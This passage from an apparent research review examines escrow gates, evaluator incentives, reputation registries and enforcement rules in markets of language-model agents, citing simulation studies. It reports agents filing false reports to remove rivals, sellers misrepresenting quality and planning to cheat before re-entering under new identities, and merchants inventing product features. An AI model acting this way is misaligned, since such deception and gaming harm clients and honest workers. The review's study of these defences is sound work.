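A gate that does well in testing can still leave good work unpaid if whoever controls it ignores its result, runs it late or never runs it.

### An accurate check that nobody has to run

Sun and colleagues tested this problem by running the ERC-8183 escrow on a private test copy of Ethereum. They chose jobs with only one right answer. The worker had to compute the hash of one of four technical documents, and a separate program computed the correct hash for comparison. The researchers tried three arrangements for the evaluator:

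- Whoever controls a single address can accept or reject anything.
- A program recomputes the hash and decides, but only an operator can start it.
- The same program decides, and the worker can start it too.

For each document, they staged seven cases before the deadline. Four involved correct work: an ordinary job, one the evaluator tried to complete twice, one where it rejected the correct hash, and one where it stayed silent. The other three involved a wrong hash that the evaluator approved, a mismatched input, and a replaced submission. Three further cases tested what happened after the deadline.

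| Who controls the verdict | Bad work paid | Good work paid | Paid after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single address | 12 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 12 |
| A program that only the operator can start | 0 of 12 | 8 of 16 | 0 of 12 |
| A program that the worker can also start | 0 of 12 | 16 of 16 | 0 of 12 |

The program prevented every payment for bad work, but at first it did not help workers who had done good work. The operator could no longer reject a correct hash, but the worker still went unpaid if the operator did not run the program. Letting the worker start the program solved all eight of these cases.

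Sun and colleagues decided how many dishonest approvals, wrongful rejections and silences to include, so these figures show what the escrow allows but not how often evaluators misbehave in real markets. The solution needs a job that a program can check exactly, which rules out the commentary in the grain-price report. Running the check on the blockchain took about 3 to 21 times as much computation as recording an acceptance, even though the documents were short. The worker also has to start the check before either the job expires or the evaluator rejects it.

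The program must also be able to read the answer. In a related test, eight language models made 64 attempts at similar jobs. All 64 computed the right hash, but only 55 reported it in the required format. With the operator silent, the worker-started check paid for only those 55. It paid for all 64 once the researchers added a rule for extracting the hash from surrounding text.

In a separate simulation, the worker could start a backup check only if the evaluator rejected the work or didn't respond. In 5 of 11 conditions with good work, the evaluator instead sent an unusable approval, for example one that named the wrong task or had expired. The escrow didn't release payment for these approvals, but they still counted as approvals under the rules, so the worker couldn't start the backup check. The terms should therefore let a worker start the check whenever it lacks a valid approval.

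### Temptations and weak points

If a program can't determine whether the work is acceptable, someone has to judge it, and that party may have a stake in the result. A client that judges its own jobs saves the fee by rejecting them, while a marketplace that earns a commission on completed jobs gains by accepting them. An independent evaluator avoids both conflicts, but a dishonest worker can try to corrupt the evaluator.

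Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe four threats to evaluators in *SoK: Security of Autonomous LLM Agents in Agentic Commerce*. They propose countermeasures as a set, and most of these help against more than one threat.

| Threat | What happens | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery | A worker privately pays the evaluator to accept bad work | Evaluators post a bond, which they lose for misconduct |
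| Many fake evaluators | One party registers many evaluators to increase its chance of selection | A committee large enough to tolerate some dishonest members |
| Shared control | The same party runs the worker and the evaluator | Attestations of independence, and monitoring for unusual approval patterns |
| Substitution | An attacker interferes with the assignment and inserts its own evaluator | Random selection that nobody can predict and anyone can verify |

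Mao and colleagues class collusion against escrows among the more speculative attacks in their survey, because few sources support it directly. The countermeasures have limits. An attestation can show what software an evaluator runs, but it may not reveal that two evaluators have the same owner. Random selection helps little if one party controls most of the pool. Sun and colleagues point to Kleros, a blockchain arbitration service that selects jurors in proportion to their stake. A party therefore can't increase its total chance of selection by splitting a fixed stake among many identities.

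An evaluator without a bond risks only its future income from judging, which may be close to nothing for a new identity. Sun and colleagues calculate how large a bond must be to make bribery unprofitable:

b > g/(tq)

Here b is each evaluator's bond, g is the attacker's gain, t is the number of approvals the attacker needs and q is the chance that an evaluator loses its bond for a false approval. If an attacker gains 10 from getting an invented invoice table accepted, and the market catches and penalizes 10 percent of false approvals, a single evaluator needs a bond above 100. If three evaluators must all approve, each needs a bond above about 33.

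For work that calls for judgement, q may be very low because it is hard to prove that an approval was dishonest. Sun and colleagues also warn that penalizing only false approvals encourages evaluators to reject work when in doubt, which would raise β. Bonds also don't help if a worker can fool the evaluators instead of paying them, which is easier when all the evaluators use the same model.

### Who loses when no verdict comes

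ERC-8183 refunds the client if a job expires, so the worker bears the cost of a silent evaluator. A market could instead pay the worker by default. Suppose a share s of submissions receives no verdict in time, regardless of quality. The two defaults change the error rates as follows:

Refund: d becomes d + s(1 − d), and β becomes β + s(1 − β)

Payment: d becomes d(1 − s), and β becomes β(1 − s)

The table applies these formulas to the retail gate from the customer-service test, assuming 10 percent of submissions get no verdict. The last two columns give the average profit on the invoice job without a stake.

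| If no verdict comes | d | β | Reliable agent | Adversarial agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never happens | 60.6% | 17.4% | 1.26 | 3.94 |
| Client gets a refund | 64.5% | 25.7% | 0.43 | 3.55 |
| Worker gets paid | 54.5% | 15.7% | 1.43 | 4.55 |

The refund takes two-thirds of the reliable agent's profit but only a tenth of the cheat's. Paying by default helps both agents, but it helps the cheat more.

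But an evaluator's silence is unlikely to be random. If a refund is the default, a client that controls the evaluator can get its money back after every job by doing nothing. If payment is the default, a dishonest worker benefits from making the evaluator fail. Some AI judges fail often even when nobody is trying to make them. When Sun and colleagues asked GLM-5.3 to score 120 answers, it ran out of its text allowance on 38 of them.

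The same experiment shows that recovering missing verdicts can lead to payment for poor answers as well as good ones. Sun and colleagues sent the decisions of 14 AI judges and two panels through the escrow under two format rules, with 1,920 settlements for each rule. Under the strict rule, 232 jobs (12 percent) expired without a usable verdict. The more tolerant rule recovered verdicts for 91 of them, which led to 67 payments and 24 rejections. The judges had approved all 67 newly paid answers, but 40 fell below the standard set by human ratings and 27 met it.

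Some systems, called "optimistic", pay after a waiting period unless someone challenges the work. This is fast and cheap, but it relies on an honest challenger with the money, time and ability to find the fault. If nobody can easily check the work, the system in effect pays by default.

A market that instead sends the work to a second evaluator can withhold the first one's fee, but the deadline must leave time for the extra check. In one of Sun and colleagues' simulations, a verdict had to reach another blockchain by time step 12 and delivery could take ten steps, so a backup check had to finish by step 2, the same step the first verdict was due. An operator can avoid this by adding up the longest time each stage might take and then setting the expiry date.

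The terms should also specify what happens to a late verdict. In ERC-8183, the money stays in escrow after expiry until someone requests the refund, and the evaluator can still accept the work until then. This explains the eight late payments in the first experiment. A worker who has done good work may benefit from the delay, but a client that expects an acceptance can try to claim its refund first.

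### A second check on appeal

Sun and colleagues suggest appeals with limited costs as one way to get good work accepted, but they do not test them. Since a rejection in ERC-8183 is final, an appeal has to take place before the verdict reaches the escrow. For the invoice job, it could work like this:

1. The evaluator gives a provisional verdict and a reason. A separate contract holds the verdict back from the escrow.
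2. A rejected worker has one day to appeal. It deposits 5 units, the cost of the second check, and can point to evidence but can't change the work.
3. The market picks a second evaluator at random. This evaluator applies the same terms without seeing the first verdict.
4. The contract sends the final verdict to the escrow before the job expires. A worker that wins gets its deposit back.

Suppose the first check is the retail gate, and the second catches 95 percent of bad work and wrongly rejects 3 percent of good work. These second rates are assumptions, not measurements. If every rejected worker appeals and the two checks make independent errors, the final rates are

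β × β₂ = 17.4% × 3% = 0.5%

d × d₂ = 60.6% × 95% = 57.6%

Letting workers appeal can greatly reduce β, but it can't raise d, because work that the first gate wrongly accepts never reaches the second check and a few cheats win their appeals.

The deposit discourages those cheats from appealing, because a cheat that appeals has a 5 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 95 percent chance of losing 5, for an average loss of 4.25. A reliable agent that appeals gains 9.55 on average. If only reliable agents appeal, d stays at 60.6 percent.

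| Procedure | d | β | Reliable agent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | 60.6% | 17.4% | 1.26 |
| Every rejected worker appeals | 57.6% | 0.5% | 2.92 |
| Only reliable agents appeal | 60.6% | 0.5% | 2.92 |
| Only reliable agents appeal, and the second check repeats half of the first one's mistakes | 60.6% | 9.0% | 1.66 |

The last row may be closer to what happens in practice, because both evaluators may misread unclear acceptance terms in the same way. The second check should therefore use better evidence than the first. The retail gate had access only to the end of each conversation, so a second evaluator with access to the retailer's database could correct mistakes that another reading of the same messages would miss.

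Someone also has to pay for successful appeals. If the mistakes are independent, successful appeals cost the market about 0.84 per good job, compared with 5 for running the second check on every submission. Even if the worker paid for its successful appeals, its average profit would be 2.08, above the 1.26 it earns without an appeal. But a check that costs 5 makes little sense for a job that pays 1.

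Clients could also have the right to appeal. If they challenged 30 percent of the bad work that the first gate accepted, d would rise from 60.6 percent to about 72 percent. Like workers, they should have to pay a deposit.

### When a bad record costs little

Bans and bad reviews work only if the party that cheated can't easily start again under another name. Gatta and colleagues treat reputation as capital made up of an agent's score and the length of the record behind it. Both bring in more business, so an agent with a better reputation has more to lose by cheating but can also steal more.

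If there is no stake and the cost of doing the work is left out, cheating brings a larger immediate gain than honesty when

(θ − f)v > κ

Here, v is the value of the business clients currently entrust to the agent, and θ is the share of v the agent could take by cheating. The agent's fee for honest work, as a share of v, is f, and κ is the direct cost of recovering afterwards.

A version of the invoice job shows why an agent might be tempted to exploit a good record. Under the retail gate, inventing a table earns 2.68 more on average than honest work. If a new identity costs 50, an agent that cheats on one job and has to start again loses money. But an agent whose record brings it 100 jobs at once could gain 268 by cheating on all of them, or 218 after paying for a new identity. It has a reason to stay honest only if its old identity would earn at least 218 more in future profits than a new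 one.

The punishment also depends on whether the market links a violation to the agent's record. In the model, an agent that keeps its identity after cheating can also keep its long history and lose only part of its score. If a new review counts for 10 percent of the total, a rating of zero lowers a score of 95 only to 85.5. A stake adds a penalty that the agent can't escape by changing its name. The model is theoretical and doesn't estimate how often real agents face this choice.

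### Reviews in the ERC-8004 registry

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how reputation works in practice. It covers every registration and review recorded under ERC-8004, the companion standard to ERC-8183, on three blockchains from ERC-8004's launch until May 13, 2026.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
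| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviews without proof of payment or a link to a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The registry stops owners from reviewing their own agents, but an owner can get around this with a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever hired the agent. Sun and colleagues found the same weakness in a smaller sample, where none of the 219 readable review files contained a task or job number in the expected fields.

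Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source, which suggests but does not prove that one party controlled them. The percentages also don't show large differences in scale. On BNB Smart Chain, 76 reviewers wrote all 29,444 reviews.

Cheap reviews can harm reliable agents as well as promote bad ones. The registry's built-in summary takes a plain average and allows extremely large values. According to Xiong and colleagues, one extreme review could reduce the most-reviewed agent's score to zero, even though that agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9.

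Under the standard, markets are warned against unfiltered averages and expected to choose reviewers they trust. Xiong and colleagues also recommend requiring evidence of a real transaction, using medians and limiting the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. An escrow market can already link each review to a completed job, but a party could still hire its own agent for little more than the transaction fees.

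The study did not measure whether false scores caused clients to lose money. Most agents also had little business to protect. On Base, the median agent had received only $0.70 in payments that the researchers could attribute to it, though that is about 259 times the median cost of manipulating a score there.

### Limiting exposure without knowing who is honest

A market that can't reliably identify cheats can still limit how much clients might lose to them. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) propose a system in which agents extend limited trust to one another. A client can pay a worker only if a chain of trust connects them and has enough unused capacity.

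Suppose two honest agents each extend 10 units of trust to an adversary. The adversary creates thousands of fake agents, which claim to trust one another for 1,000 units each. Any payment from an honest client to one of these agents must still pass through the two original links, so honest clients can have at most 20 units at risk at any time.

Each payment reserves trust along its route. Positive or neutral feedback releases that trust for later payments, while negative feedback uses it up permanently. This system limits how much the client can lose, but the worker receives the money immediately, with no check on the work first.

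Clients could abuse the feedback rule by making false complaints that use up the trust honest workers need. A malicious client must first pay honest workers and give them positive feedback, which creates the trust it needs to route payments through them. The system also limits the length of each route. With a limit of four links, every 10 units that malicious clients pay to honest workers can destroy at most 30 units of trust between honest agents.

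In tests with up to 10,000 fake identities, clients' exposure stayed within the limit. The tests used a network based on Ethereum transactions as well as artificial payments. Approving a typical payment cost $0.04 to $0.21, at most about 2 percent of the price of a $10 job, but this could exceed the price of a very cheap one.

The system starts with a set of trusted agents that it assumes are honest. A reliable newcomer has to pay one of them for its first link and can take only small jobs until others extend more trust to it. An adversarial agent could also build trust through good work and then cheat, but honest clients would risk no more than the trust they had given it.

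## What happens to violations when a whole market is gated

Workers may respond to a gate by cheating less, hiding their cheating better or leaving the market, and some may use the rules against honest rivals. A test on a fixed set of submissions can't show these reactions, so researchers run a simulated market under different rules and compare the results.

The ideal comparison for a task market would count both the violations that clients still pay for and the good work that goes unpaid. Each experiment below provides part of this. Most involve selling goods or advertising rather than doing jobs, and several test penalties after a sale instead of a check before payment.

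### Removing agents that others report

Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, simulated three markets where language-model agents compete. In one, up to 64 agents advertise products on social media. In another, up to 64 chatbots compete in pairs to give the answer that simulated users prefer. In the third, up to 20 fishing businesses share a lake. Each market has rules, such as a ban on deceptive claims, and half of the agents are bad actors. Agents can report one another, and an agent that the system removes earns nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds.

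The researchers created four types of bad actor. They trained the first on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these markets. They used prompts to tell the second to win at all costs, hint to the third that it could misuse reports, and openly tell the fourth to do so. Three markets and four types of bad actor make 12 combinations.

The simplest rule removes every agent that anyone reports. It failed because bad agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. Even agents trained on bad advice did this, though nobody had trained or told them to. In the advertising and chatbot markets with these agents, the rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing market, agents with the "win at all costs" prompt filed so many false reports that the rule removed most participants within three rounds.

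Ye and Steinhardt then tried four other rules, all of which use a small language model to check reports. To compare the rules, they plotted the share of violators removed (the true-positive rate) against the share of good agents removed (the false-positive rate) as each run progressed. Each rule's score is the area under this curve divided by the area that random removal would give. A score of 2 means that the rule removed, on average, twice as many violators as random removal would for the same loss of good agents.

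| Rule | What happens after a report | Lowest score | Highest score | Combinations where it did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The system removes the reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 |
| Checked | The system removes the agent if the check confirms the report | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 |
| Backfire | As above, but a rejected report removes the reporter | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 |
| RepVote | Reports from unreliable agents count for less | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 |
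| EscRepVote | As above, and each further false report costs more | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 |

The naive rule did worse than random removal in five of the 12 combinations. Backfire did best against agents prompted to misuse reports, since they soon got themselves removed. But honest agents sometimes file mistaken reports, and the checking model makes mistakes too. In the advertising market with aggressive agents, Backfire and EscRepVote had removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire had removed roughly twice as large a share of good agents.

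EscRepVote was the most consistent. According to Ye and Steinhardt, their best rule had half the false-positive rate of the naive rule for the same share of violators removed. It gives each agent a reputation as a reporter:

reputation = (2 + v) / [3 + v + 3(1 + 2 + … + f)]

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that the check confirmed, and f is the number that it rejected. A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to the target's suspicion score, and the system checks the target once this score reaches 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone. After one rejected report, its reputation falls to 1/3, and it needs support from other reporters to trigger a check. After two, its reputation falls to 1/6.

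Under EscRepVote, an agent needs six confirmed reports to recover from one rejected report, and 18 to recover from two. Under RepVote, it needs only two for each rejected report. An agent that files 300 reports could therefore include 100 false ones under RepVote without falling below its starting reputation, but only nine under EscRepVote.

The escalating penalty would eventually weaken honest reporters too. If the check rejects 5 percent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls below 2/3 at the sixth rejection, after about 120 reports, and keeps falling. A 15-round experiment is probably too short to show this. A market could avoid the problem by letting old rejections expire.

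The labels also add some uncertainty. A language model decided which agents had broken a rule, and a single violation made an agent a violator. The model agreed with a stronger judge about 81 to 89 percent of the time and tended to miss violations, so some of the "good" agents that the system removed may actually have been violators. The scores also measure which agents were removed, not how much cheating remained in the market.

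In a task market, the same problem could arise with complaints from clients or rival workers. If the operator acts on complaints without checking them, adversarial agents have another way to hurt reliable ones.

### Staking money on a claim

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares ratings alone with ratings plus a financial penalty. Its simulation, TruthMarketTwin, uses GPT-4o for all buyers and sellers. The platform fixes prices, and sellers choose what quality to produce and what quality to advertise. Buyers can rate sellers in both versions of the market. In one version, sellers can also attach a "warrant" to a claim of high quality, which puts $8 at stake. A buyer who received a worse product can pay $1 to challenge the claim and collect the $8.

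An honest sale of a high-quality product earns the seller $4. Selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns $6, but a successful challenge turns this into a loss of $2. Honest high-quality sales therefore pay better on average once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims. False claims lose money on average only when buyers challenge more than three-quarters of them.

The table shows averages over five runs.

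| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| All sales | 357.0 | 461.6 |
| Misrepresented share | 12.8% | 3.0% |
| Sellers' profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' net benefit | 776 | 1,485 |

Misrepresentation fell while trade grew, so the penalty did not deter sellers. But a challenge succeeds only if the claim was false, so an honest seller can never lose its stake. If buyers challenged every sale and the verdicts had the retail gate's false-rejection rate of 17.4 percent, an honest high-quality sale would earn $2.61 on average instead of $4.

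The effect of warrants also varied with market conditions. In further tests, sellers could exchange messages, and the researchers used these messages to put them under financial pressure. The ratings-only market then had between 7.4 and 9.8 misrepresented sales, compared with 45.8 originally. Warrants reduced them to zero when platform fees rose and to 1.0 when sellers were in debt, but only from 9.8 to 8.0 during a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that a price war weakens warrants because it reduces the profit from honest sales.

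Before acting, sellers answered questions about their plans. In the ratings-only market, every seller planned to exploit the approaching end of the simulation, when its rating would no longer matter. About 63 percent indicated that they intended to return under a new identity. A stake can still deter such sellers.

### Penalties based on complaints

TruthMarketTwin reveals a product's quality to its buyer after the sale. In many real markets nobody can easily establish the truth, and the operator sees only complaints, some of them mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a penalty for this situation. It simulates 30 merchants writing product listings over five rounds, and repeats the experiment with four language models.

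Instructions to be honest had little effect under competitive pressure. Between 63 and 80 percent of the features that merchants added to their listings were false, depending on the model. In Ghosh's coding experiment, by contrast, a plain ban almost eliminated one kind of cheating by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The proposed penalty lowers a merchant's rating, which reduces its sales:

penalty = c(1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

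D is the share of buyers who complain, and τ is the share that the platform tolerates. The merchant's current rating is r, on a scale from 0 to 1, while c and λ set the severity of the penalty. In the simulation, about 5 percent of satisfied buyers complain by mistake and τ is about 7.5 percent. A complaint rate of 6 percent therefore brings no penalty, while a rate of 17.5 percent exceeds the tolerance by ten points. With λ at 3.6, the penalty for the same excess is 4.6 times as large for a merchant with a perfect rating as for one with a rating of zero. The researchers assume that buyers scrutinise trusted merchants less, so a smaller share of the buyers misled by those merchants complain.

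Honest merchants kept all of their sales under the new rule, but only 89 percent when its tolerance threshold was removed. They kept 91 percent under a flat penalty for every complaint and 96 percent under three standard reputation formulas. The 100 percent result is partly built into the simulation, because its honest merchants receive only the expected level of mistaken complaints. A real seller with unusually demanding customers might exceed the threshold.

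The threshold also allows some lying. A merchant could mislead up to about 2.3 percent of buyers without losing its good rating, or 12.5 percent if mistaken complaints were four times as common. When Yang and colleagues told the models to exploit the threshold, the models misled 24 to 35 percent of buyers and lost their good ratings.

The penalty alone barely changed how much merchants lied. They became more honest only when the software also reminded them, after their rating fell, to reconsider their recent changes. When the merchants kept this reminder in memory, the share of added features that were false fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that lied most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. A generic reminder given at the same times had no such effect.

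The models in this experiment apparently did not connect their falling sales with their own false claims. This is a problem for the deterrence formulas used to set stakes, which assume that a worker weighs its expected losses. A task market could explain each penalty to the worker, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether this would change the behavior of an agent whose owner wanted it to cheat.

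### Stopping a bad deal before it pays

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compares penalties with a rule that makes cheating impossible. Eighteen agents running on DeepSeek-V3 bartered three goods for 200 rounds. Each agent could produce one good and needed the other two. In an ordinary trade, an agent could take its partner's goods and deliver nothing in return. Ng and Shen added "trolls", scripted agents that always cheat: four after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150.

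Under mediation, a neutral program carries out the exchange for free if both agents choose to use it, so neither can cheat. The table shows the average benefit to each honest agent, after production costs.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50, no trolls | Rounds 151–200, 16 trolls | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Agents may drop and add trading partners | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
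| Automatic fines and suspensions | 318 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Messages only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints with a filing fee | 206 | 189 | 852 |
| Agents pay to punish others | 189 | 160 | 685 |

Some forms of enforcement did more harm than the cheating they were meant to stop. Before any trolls arrived, agents with contracts were 15 percent worse off than agents with messages alone. The gap was 35 percent for agents with the complaint system and 41 percent for those that could pay to punish others.

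Contracts reduced trade from 12,563 exchanges to 2,717, partly because agents often let offers expire or refused to sign. Agents broke 21 percent of the contracts that came due. Under mediation, 58 percent of trades went through the mediator, and Ng and Shen report no cheating in the rest.

These results come from one run per rule, so small differences between rules mean little. When Ng and Shen replaced the scripted trolls with language-model agents, the most effective of the six attacks lowered honest agents' benefit by 13 percent, while one poorly designed attack raised it by 14 percent. They attribute the increase to extra trading, but it could also be ordinary variation between runs.

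Mediation resembles an escrow with a gate that makes no mistakes, because the mediator only has to transfer a known quantity of goods. Evaluating a contract summary is much harder, and the evaluator's errors could cancel much of the benefit.

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an accurate inspection could reduce the profit from cheating in a second-hand market. It simulates markets in which 100 agents buy, sell and negotiate. Five language models each controlled the same 20 agents for a week in each of three markets. They did so first with ordinary instructions and then, in a separate copy of the market, with instructions to exploit other traders.

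| | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed deals with a tested seller | 916 | 1,109 |
| Completed despite an unavailable or overstated item | 141 (15.4%) | 370 (33.4%) |
| Of these, deals that inspection would have stopped | 137 | 356 |
| Weekly earnings per tested agent | $20 | $33 |
| Weekly earnings after inspection | $17.65 | $18.18 |

Wang and colleagues calculated the effect of inspection from the completed deals. They assumed that a buyer who inspects an item before confirming the deal will notice any problem and refuse. The remaining bad deals go through because the buyers confirmed without inspecting. In this calculation, inspection cuts the extra income that adversarial instructions bring from about $13 a week to about 50 cents.

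But the agents never faced this inspection, so they couldn't adapt to it. Also, no good item can be rejected in the calculation, so it shows the benefit of a gate without the harm from false rejections.

Inspection does not prevent other violations. Under ordinary instructions, 27 percent of agreed deals still counted as complete after inspection even though a tested agent had broken at least one rule, such as by sharing personal details or confirming a deal too early. Sales and purchase targets with deadlines can also make violations more common. When Wang and colleagues gave the agents such targets, attempts to promise one item to several buyers rose from 71 to 107, although the instructions did not ask for cheating.

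### How fairly agents pay for good work

The experiment closest to a task market is Liu, Shang and Jin's *Diagon* (2026). Twenty-five agents, five from each of five language models, post jobs, bid for them, do the work and judge the results. The jobs come from existing benchmarks and include office tasks such as document editing and data analysis. A client must pay at least half of the agreed price and decides how much of the other half to pay after inspecting the work, without seeing the benchmark's score.

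Clients paid less than 95 percent of the agreed price for 14 percent of adequate work, defined as work that scored at least 0.5 out of 1. They were also poor at judging partly successful work. For scores between 0 and 0.5, the correlation between quality and payment was only 0.16.

The 14 percent figure is similar to a false-rejection rate, but it includes both honest mistakes and deliberate underpayment, which benefits clients because they keep whatever they withhold. Asking agents to be honest or collaborative did not reliably reduce the problem.

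Guaranteeing half the fee limits how much reliable agents lose when clients underpay for good work. In the invoice job, if clients paid only 5 of the agreed 10 for 14 percent of good work, the reliable agent's average profit would fall from 3 to 2.30. If clients could refuse the whole fee equally often, it would fall to 1.60. But an adversarial agent would also receive 5 for every invented table, even if clients recognised all of them as worthless. The guarantee is therefore much safer in a market that screens its workers or takes a stake from them.

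Liu and colleagues also found that rules that sound reasonable can have unwanted effects. When agents could see which model their trading partners used, they traded much less with agents running on other models, and the work did not improve. In the standard market, the poorest agent drops out every six rounds and a copy of the richest replaces it. When the researchers replaced three agents every three rounds instead, the quality of work and agents' wealth fell.

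### From simulated markets to real ones

Several simplifications affect whether these results would carry over to a real task market. The table shows where the cheating came from, whether enforcement could mistakenly hurt an honest agent, and whether agents could join or leave.

| Experiment | Source of cheating | Mistakes against honest agents | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and Steinhardt | Training or prompts | Yes, through false reports and faulty checks | Removed agents cannot return |
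| Lei and colleagues | Profit | No, challenges are always decided correctly | Sellers can leave and return |
| Yang and colleagues | Competitive pressure | Yes, through mistaken complaints | Fixed group of merchants |
| Ng and Shen | Scripts, prompts and self-interest | Possible with automatic fines, which also apply to agents that trade too little | Trolls join on a schedule |
| Wang and colleagues | Mainly prompts | No, inspection rejects only bad items | Fixed group of traders |
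| Liu and colleagues | Self-interest | Yes, through clients' judgements | Poorest agents replaced |

The two largest improvements for buyers and clients may be smaller in a real market. Warrants cut misrepresented sales by more than two-thirds, and inspection almost eliminated the extra profit from cheating, but both experiments used verdicts that never went against an honest seller. This was possible because the researchers' software recorded the true quality of every item. A market operator would have to rely on a gate that makes mistakes.

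Adversaries in these experiments mostly followed fixed scripts or prompts, like the malicious agents in the DART simulation. The exception was Ng and Shen, who repeatedly tried to improve their attack, but only against mediation. Real attackers could keep trying for months and share what they learn.

The choice of model also matters a lot. In *BazaarBench*, adversarial instructions raised GPT-5.4's share of bad completed deals from 14 to 55 percent, but GPT-5.5's only from 13 to 16 percent. A market experiment with one model could therefore make the same rule look essential or almost unnecessary, depending on the model. TruthMarketTwin and the barter market each used a single model. Ye and Steinhardt confirmed with a second model that bad actors misuse reports, but their main comparison of the rules used only one.

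The results also depend on the share of bad actors, which was half in Ye and Steinhardt's experiments. In a more honest market, good agents would make up a larger share of those removed, just as good work made up more of the retail gate's rejections. Ruan and Zhang make only 15 percent of agents adversarial in their AgentCity simulation and add ten free-riders halfway through, but they leave the full test of AgentCity's defences to a companion paper.

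Easily created identities would weaken EscRepVote, as they do other reputation systems. An agent with two rejected reports needs 18 confirmed ones to get back to 2/3, where a new account starts. An agent that has been removed could also return under a new account. Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve for adversaries with unlimited identities, and it is safer to assume such adversaries in an open market.

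Honest agents can also leave a real market, as reliable agents do in the lemons model. Agents in the barter experiment had nowhere else to go, so they kept trading for 200 rounds even under the worst rules.
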